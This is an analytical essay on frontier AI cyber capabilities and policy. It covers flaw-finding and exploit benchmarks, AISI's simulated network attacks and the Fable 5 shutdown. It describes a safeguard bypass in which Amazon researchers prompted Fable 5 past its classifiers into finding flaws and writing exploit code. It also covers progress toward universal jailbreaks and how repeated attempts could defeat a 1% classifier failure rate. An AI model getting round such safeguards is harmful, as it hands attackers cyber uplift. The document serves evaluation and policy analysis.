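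Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access at launch, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more on 2 June. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

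Finding a flaw is a different skill from developing an exploit, the working code or input that takes advantage of it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on Anthropic's red-team site, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call exploit development one of the main reasons for the restricted release of Mythos Preview. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks. A model that only recognises the flaws therefore matches just part of the capability that worried Anthropic.

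### One function at a time

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, tested eight models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The first, in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, was 17 years old. It was a textbook mistake in which the program copied data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data would fit. The second, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and much subtler. It depended on how several conditions combined when a counter wrapped around from very large numbers to small ones.

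Fort gave the models only the function that contained the flaw. For FreeBSD he also explained that the function handled data from the network. For OpenBSD he asked the models to consider what happens when the counter wraps around, which is a strong hint. Each model gave a single answer and had no tools.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as sound.

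A reader then pointed out that the smaller gpt-oss model still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both the faulty and the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three models raised a false alarm every time, and only gpt-oss-120b never did.

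This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored the same. Fort acknowledges that his prompt may have nudged the models towards finding something.

### AISLE's argument

Fort divides security work into separate tasks: choosing where to look, recognising a flaw, ruling out false alarms, writing a fix and, for some purposes, building an exploit. These tasks need different abilities, and the best model for one may be poor at another, so his argument doesn't depend on small models being as good as Mythos. The model that solved the OpenBSD flaw failed a simple exercise with a short program that looked unsafe but wasn't, while a smaller model from the same family passed.

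Fort concludes that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning the software and expertise used to select code, check findings and earn maintainers' trust. Users can run a cheap model on every file, whereas the cost of an expensive one forces them to guess where to look. Enough adequate models searching all the code may therefore find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant model searching part of it. Fort worries that presenting a restricted model as essential will discourage organisations from using tools they already have, and leave one company in control of an important means of defence. He accepts that Mythos is probably outstanding and that building exploits may still require a model of its class, but he considers exploits less important for defenders.

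A test by another security company, Semgrep, provides some independent support for the claim that rankings change with the task. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 at finding web application flaws that let a user open someone else's records. The comparison was uneven, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw.

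AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a system that finds and fixes flaws using any company's model, and that product is worth more if the system matters more than the model. AISLE later promoted itself with the headline "'Mythos' at Home, and It's Called AISLE". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a security tester, reports that the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier advises AISLE and cited its research when he called Mythos marketing hype. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it gains if people believe its model is unique. Fort deserves credit for publishing the transcripts and the damaging false-alarm results, but tests by people who sell neither product are especially valuable here.

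### Whole files and whole codebases

The obvious objection to the first test was that picking out the faulty function is much of the work. Fort responded with a simple scanner. *System Over Model* describes how a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds.

Fort ran six models three times each on the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. This supports his claim that a good system can make up for a model's weaknesses. However, the second figure appears to include only false reports of that flaw, so the models may have raised other false alarms about the same file.

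He then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that line, to scan about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another, about 26 years old. These experiments cost less than $100 in total.

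That is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without anyone telling them where to look, but weaker evidence that they would have found the flaws Mythos found. In a full scan, AISLE would have noticed the FreeBSD flaw only if the model had both reported it and ranked it near the top of hundreds of findings. Fort tested only whether the model reported it. He also doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner.

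False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase than in one function. Suppose 50 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the sound files. It would report 45 flawed files and nearly 1,750 sound ones, so someone would have to check about 40 reports for each flawed file found.

Other groups that gave models more code got mixed results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each by giving them a whole file and telling them to find the vulnerability. The forum essay reports that none identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. But in Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 found both and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD one. The same models did better in Vidoc's test, which suggests that elicitation accounts for much of the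 difference.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes a more controlled test at University College London. Three models received the relevant files for six flaws linked to Mythos and had three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in one and Kimi K2 in none, although Kimi K2 suggested the most candidates. No model found the OpenBSD flaw, and Kimi K2 missed the FreeBSD flaw that it had recognised when Fort showed it only the vulnerable function.

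David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give is that of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so it's unclear which model produced the Claude result. The study also used only vulnerable code, so it can't measure false alarms.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with context or a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models, and 1 in part |
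| Fort, scanner | One file, with an AI-written briefing | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
| Semgrep | One file | 0 of 5 models | 0 of 5 models |
| David and Gervais | One or two files | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

None of these groups ran Mythos under the same conditions. VentureBeat reports that Mythos's search for the OpenBSD flaw cost Anthropic about $20,000, and that the often-quoted $50 covers only the successful run, which nobody could have identified in advance. At $50 per run, that budget would pay for 400 runs. A model with a 1% chance of success per run would have a 98% chance of finding the flaw in 400 runs, but only a 3% chance in three. The zeros in the London study therefore don't show that the other models would fail with Anthropic's budget.

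A better system can also help a cheap model considerably. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that its AI agent for finding flaws, running on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, found one in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had already found. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39.

### What Mythos added for defenders

Evidence from real software projects comes closer to measuring uplift. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that Mythos found anything more advanced than those tools had.

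Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security flaws in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos, according to the forum essay. Curl is smaller, does less and had already been searched many times, so new flaws are hard to find there. In one respect, curl is also a fair test of marginal risk, because other models had already helped to clean up its code before Mythos examined it.

Mosk compared the partners with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had other AI models but not Mythos. The partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the other firms, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and attackers did not exploit more of them.

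This study comes closer to measuring uplift than any of the rediscovery tests, because it compares what real companies achieved with and without Mythos. But Anthropic bars firms controlled from China or Russia from all its models, so the comparison group lacked its public models too. The gap may therefore overstate what Mythos added to the best tools already on sale. Anthropic also chose the partners. They received large credits as well as the model, so some of the increase probably came from spending more on the search. The study measures uplift for large companies defending their own code, which could be very different from uplift for an attacker with little money or skill.

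### Working exploits

None of the small models in Fort's tests built a working exploit. He asked them how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they suggested suitable techniques, but he did not test any of them. None proposed the method Mythos used to get around a limit on the size of the attack, although several proposed other methods.

Sceptics have a stronger example in Opus 4.6, which was already on the market. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that FreeBSD published a fix on 26 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Three days after the fix, researchers used Opus 4.6 to produce two working exploits in about four hours. They started from a published flaw, whereas Anthropic says Mythos found the flaw by itself, but Opus 4.6 still matched the exploit-writing half of Anthropic's best-known demonstration.

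A match like that can occur even when one model succeeds far more often than the other. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. A test of whether each model could produce at least one exploit would have scored them equally, despite the 90-fold difference in success rates. Anthropic's trials started from known crashes, so they measured exploit development and not the search for flaws.

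Average scores can also understate a gap. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, and Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, a ratio of 1.4. But the forum essay reports that Mythos reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. The second comparison matters much more to someone who needs a complete exploit.

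### The 32-step network attack

AISI tested whether models could carry out a full attack on the simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, AISI reports that Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

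AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a version of Mythos saved later in its development finished six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, matching the first Mythos result.

Epoch AI explains that the first Mythos results came from an early internal checkpoint and that Glasswing partners received a stronger one. People who said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos were therefore often comparing it with a version that Anthropic had not released to the partners.

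Even for the early checkpoint, matching scores of three out of ten are weak evidence of equal ability. The usual exact 95% interval for the true success rate behind such a score runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower limit, a model would finish three or more of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
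|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

A model with a true success rate of 15% has a 13% chance of finishing exactly three of ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 50% has a 12% chance. Two models that both finish three could therefore easily have true success rates that differ more than threefold.

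The same uncertainty applies to the newer checkpoint's lead. If two equally good models finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. But the lead is probably real, because the newer checkpoint also finished three of ten attempts on AISI's second simulated network, which no other model had completed, and did far better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

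About 42 attempts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% success rate and a 60% one. At AISI's estimate of about $85 for a long run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, that would cost around $3,600 per model. Even at five times that price, it would cost less than $18,000 per model, which seems cheap for evidence that could affect who gets access to a model. The average number of steps completed is also more informative than the number of finished runs, because it gives more credit to a run that stops at step 28 than to one that stops at step 5.

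### What each test can compare

Fort's first test shows that anyone who already has the faulty FreeBSD function can get a correct explanation of that flaw from a cheap model, so the explanation from Mythos adds almost nothing for them. His scanner supports the claim that cheap models can find some real flaws in large codebases. Neither test compares how reliably two models find subtle flaws or the exploits they write.

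AISI's test compares models on whole attacks against a weak network. It supports the claim that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, had some of the attacking ability Anthropic was withholding. That weakens the case for restricting Mythos because of this ability alone. The test doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could find decades-old flaws in heavily tested software or exploit them as reliably as Mythos.

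As in the twenty-step example, two models can perform almost equally on a test of one step but very differently over a whole attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30% of attacks would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 60% would succeed 98.4% of the time.

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.

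These omissions affect comparisons between models as well as estimates of danger. One model might finish the simulation quietly and another might finish only after many noisy mistakes, but both would get the same score. On a monitored network, defenders might stop the second model long before it finished. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations, partly because undefended networks will soon be so easy that they won't distinguish the strongest models from one another.

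## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities. In June 2026 it offered a model of the same class to everyone, with new safeguards. Three days later, after Amazon researchers got past one of those safeguards, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do everything the researchers had shown. That was probably true, but it didn't address the government's main worry, whether the safeguards would hold.

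### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had cyber safeguards and Mythos 5, which only partners in Project Glasswing could use, did not. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". Fable 5's classifiers therefore passed requests about cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

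Outsiders whom Anthropic had paid to look for ways past the classifiers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and warned that probably nobody could completely rule out universal jailbreaks.

Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main computing suppliers, also tested Fable 5. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government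 had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source on Anthropic's side said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and would not describe the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its licence requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check nationality, so it cut off everyone's access at about 10 p.m.

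| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon warns the government about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 15 June | Security experts publish an open letter against the controls |
| 26 June | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
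| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

### The eight-model comparison

On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor and already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

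Anthropic published fuller results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the less capable models that could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could match Fable 5 on the single exploit demonstration. It named eight: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and five of its own Claude models, namely Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 of Opus. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the task cannot have needed anything close to Mythos-level skill.

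Anthropic ran this comparison itself while trying to get its most valuable product back on sale. It did not publish how many attempts each model had, what instructions each received, or how often each raised false alarms. The false alarms in AISLE's FreeBSD test show why these details matter.

Still, the result is believable. A false claim would have been risky because Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated the test in an afternoon. Three of the eight models came from other companies. The main finding also fits what other testers had found about older models and simple flaws.

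If even Haiku 4.5 can produce a piece of code, a criminal gains almost nothing by getting that code from Fable 5. But a task easy enough for Haiku 4.5 is useless for telling strong models apart. Opus 4.6 tied with Fable 5 on Amazon's demonstration, although Mythos Preview had written full exploits about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox trials. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as about as strong as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 probably differ greatly in exploit-writing ability despite the tie.

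In the post that reported the comparison, Anthropic also called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. It argued that Amazon's bypass had not reached those abilities.

### Outside readings of the Amazon report

Amazon's report was not public, so few people could check that argument. Anthropic privately showed the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

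Moussouris saw nothing in it that justified export controls. She said the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model produced ordinary defensive work, in which a programmer finds a flaw, repairs it and tests the repair.

Her description may explain why people disagreed about whether the model had written an exploit. A script that checks a repair often has to try to trigger the original flaw, so a defender's test and a simple exploit demonstration can be nearly the same code. Weak models may also match strong ones more easily when a test uses publicly known flaws, which the models may have read about during training, or planted flaws, which can be easier to spot than those that survive in real software for years.

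Moussouris had read the evidence, so her account is more useful than most of the commentary. But Anthropic chose her to read it, and other experts could not check her interpretation against the report.

On 15 June, security experts published an open letter calling for an end to the controls. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports more than 100 signatories, including Alex Stamos and Rachel Tobac. They told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director that defenders were losing good tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories concede that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but deny that they are "uniquely good".

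The signatories use these tools at work, so their letter is decent evidence that other models can do much of the same everyday security work. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's report, which Moussouris says her colleagues had not read. The signatories also claim more than Anthropic's comparison supports. The Firefox trials and AISI's simulated attacks both suggest that the strongest Mythos models were well ahead of the alternatives at building exploits or completing whole attacks, even though many models could find a simple flaw.

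The most relevant outside opinion may be CAISI's. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This opinion concerns the safeguards, which the eight-model comparison does not test. However, it is reported by Anthropic, which gives no attack success rates. It is also puzzling that CAISI would rate the original safeguards so highly when it belongs to the department that issued the order. One explanation is that even the strongest safeguards available may not be strong enough for the model.

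### The government's case

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own statement that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model, and two days after its release Amazon was reporting a way past one of its safeguards. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued that the guardrails were what separated the consumer product from unrestricted cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

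On this argument, the bypass was worrying even if the code Amazon obtained was harmless, because it cast doubt on the safeguards' reliability. The developer had spent months on them but had apparently missed something that Amazon's researchers found within days. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak made it more plausible that a determined attacker would get much further.

Officials also made the much stronger claim to Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the eight-model comparison would be almost irrelevant, because nobody claims that Haiku 4.5 can match all those abilities. But the officials offered no public evidence, and Anthropic and Moussouris both describe something far narrower.

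Officials may have had evidence they could not publish. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, quotes a White House official who said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". It is unclear from the quotation whether they meant proof of a narrow bypass or a broad one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. Outsiders can't judge the evaluation without seeing its results.

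Suspected foreign use added to the concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a source's claim that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group or how it had got in. Nolan, describing the same reporting, writes that the group had used Amazon's bypass. That would be a different problem, because someone with direct access to Mythos would not need to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

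Anthropic disputed that the suspicion played a role in the order. It said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks use of its products from inside China. The two sides had already argued about a related case. The White House told Axios that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had ended its access without being threatened with export controls. Outsiders had also gained access to the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach.

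These incidents gave officials a reason to worry about who could access the model. They don't show that Fable 5's classifiers were weak, and blocking Amazon's technique would not have prevented them.

The Axios article *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports a different argument. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This argument doesn't depend on Amazon's bypass being serious, because if a new model will find many old flaws, even a short delay gives defenders time to fix some of them.

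The order also hurt defenders, though, because it took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners. They probably still had Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two new models, but taking away a better model worked against the aim of speeding up hardening.

Officials also had to explain why they restricted only Anthropic. One told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration before release. That rule is consistent if officials can say how they measure the level. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the order for lacking a formal test or an agreed threshold, and suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic may have been the real motive. Sacks denied that earlier disputes played any part, and a bad motive would not make the safeguards any stronger in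 any case.

The legal case depended partly on the same disputed fact. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's guardrails were insufficient. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied to foreigners from any country. The order also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

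### What the comparison could settle

Anthropic had the stronger argument about the demonstrated output. Someone who wanted to find the same flaws or get the same exploit code could have used any of several models that the order didn't cover, including a Chinese one. The models may still have differed in reliability, since Fable 5 might have produced the code on the first attempt and Haiku 4.5 on the twentieth. For code this simple, the extra attempts would take an attacker only a little more time and money.

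The comparison doesn't show what the model could add if its safeguards failed more widely. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique reached only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. That finding applies only to the task the researchers tried. To find out how far the technique could go, testers would have to use it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do but weaker models can't.

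A simple measure would be the share of Mythos 5's advantage that the bypass recovers:

share recovered = (F − O) / (M − O)

F, O and M are the success rates of Fable 5 with the bypass, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In an invented example, Opus 4.8 completes 5% of a set of hard attacks and Mythos 5 completes 45%. If Fable 5 with the bypass completes 7%, the bypass recovers a twentieth of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, and Anthropic is right to call it narrow. If it completes 35%, the bypass recovers three quarters, and the government is right to be alarmed.

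On a task that every model can do, F, O and M are all 100%, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Amazon's demonstration was close to such a task. Anthropic and the government could both have run a harder test during the 18-day shutdown and published the share without revealing the technique. The result would still have covered only one technique but would have addressed the actual disagreement.

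Anthropic overreached when it argued, on the night of the order, that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. The claim might be true, but that depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much an attacker gains when they do. Equal performance on one easy task doesn't help estimate either.

It is harder to say whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 deserved the same treatment. An attacker who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have access to Mythos 5, while one who got past all of GPT-5.5's would have access to GPT-5.5. There could therefore be a good reason to treat the two products differently even when their output is identical.

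A stronger model can still be the less risky product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model adds 30 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success if the attacker gets past its safeguards, which happens 1% of the time. Another adds 5 points, but attackers get past its safeguards half the time. The average increase is 0.3 points for the stronger model and 2.5 points for the weaker one. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak for the stronger model, its average increase rises to 30 points until the developer fixes the problem.

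The government could therefore reasonably demand a quick fix and a close look at the safeguards. The public evidence doesn't justify cutting off every foreign user, which in practice meant cutting off every user. Evidence of a broad bypass, or good evidence that a hostile group was already using one, would change that assessment.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

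A 1% failure rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would get through about 63% of the time. But an attack in which each of 20 steps needed its own bypass would take about 2,000 requests on average, nearly all of them blocked. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for such patterns, which makes a long attack much riskier for the attacker than getting a single answer. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and someone may find a different one.

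Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique but acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The classifier probably did more to end the shutdown than the eight-model comparison did. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was reassuring the White House that Anthropic could limit attempts to get around the guardrails. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's pledges to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with other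 companies. By then, OpenAI was limiting its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, came back four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended. The government could approve Mythos 5's users one organisation at a time, and apparently found this more reassuring than limits on what the model would answer. Tech Policy Press reports that the letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for a list of named entities and their foreign employees.

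Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after they began. Officials may have finished hardening government systems by then, but they did not give that as the reason.

### Testing the product and the model underneath

Even before the shutdown, outside testers struggled to establish how capable Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, explains that the response to a blocked request depended on how a tester reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the coding app recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who connected their own software received a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the question.

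Testers therefore had to decide what they were measuring. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published scores under two rules.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's overall score barely moved, but its rank on GPQA, a science test, fell from second to 94th. Neither GPQA score measures the underlying model's ability, because the higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8 and the lower one penalises refusals. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, so the scores were least informative in the subjects where people most wanted to know how dangerous the model was.

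The fallback can make Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 appear equally capable even if they aren't. If the classifiers block every question in a cyber test of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers them all instead, so a tester comparing the two models will get about equal scores.

Other testers also reported results without the blocked tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, they reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Of the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help, it passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but the near tie with GPT-5.5 may not hold for the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers blocked.

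Anthropic's rule of storing data for 30 days, which helps it detect misuse, also made independent testing harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its private questions because Anthropic would have stored them.

None of these tests could show how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Testing that required access to Mythos 5, which most outside testers lacked. Amazon had access as a Glasswing partner, and Moussouris says its researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on the same code. Their results for Mythos would have been useful, especially on anything harder than the flaws every model could find.

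Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released Fable 5 scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a test of software work, about ten points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead had roughly halved. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the new classifier, which sends more coding requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker who got past the classifiers in July would presumably still have had Fable 5's full June lead over Opus 4.8.

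## The staged release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by comparing it with models that anyone could use. By contrast, in late June 2026 the US government reportedly asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because it resembled Mythos, which few people could use. GPT-5.6 nearly matched Mythos Preview on a well-known test of exploit-writing, but a model can score highly on that test without completing any exploits. A few days earlier OpenAI had updated another model that had a Mythos-level score on a different test, and officials had shown little public concern.

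### GPT-5.5-Cyber and CyberGym

On 22 June, ten days after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that is meant for security work and refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives the updated model's CyberGym score as 85.6%, the highest the company had measured from a single model. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Axios's *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* said it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic was fighting export controls. The White House did not respond to Axios's questions.

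CyberGym is a poor guide to whether two models are equally dangerous. Each of its 1,507 tasks gives the model a description of an old software flaw, and the model succeeds if it makes the program crash, which is still far from a working attack. Epoch AI suspects the test is essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague. Ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already public, had scored 81.8%, only two points below Mythos 5. Yet Epoch AI found even Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

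ExploitGym is harder because a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. In June OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 26% for GPT-5.5. In July it reported 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and 15.1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score fell by more than ten points between the two posts, so the conditions evidently differed, and these results can't show whether Sol was better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

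### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to know that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

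The limited preview began on 26 June, reportedly with about 20 organisations. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the default, arguing that they keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

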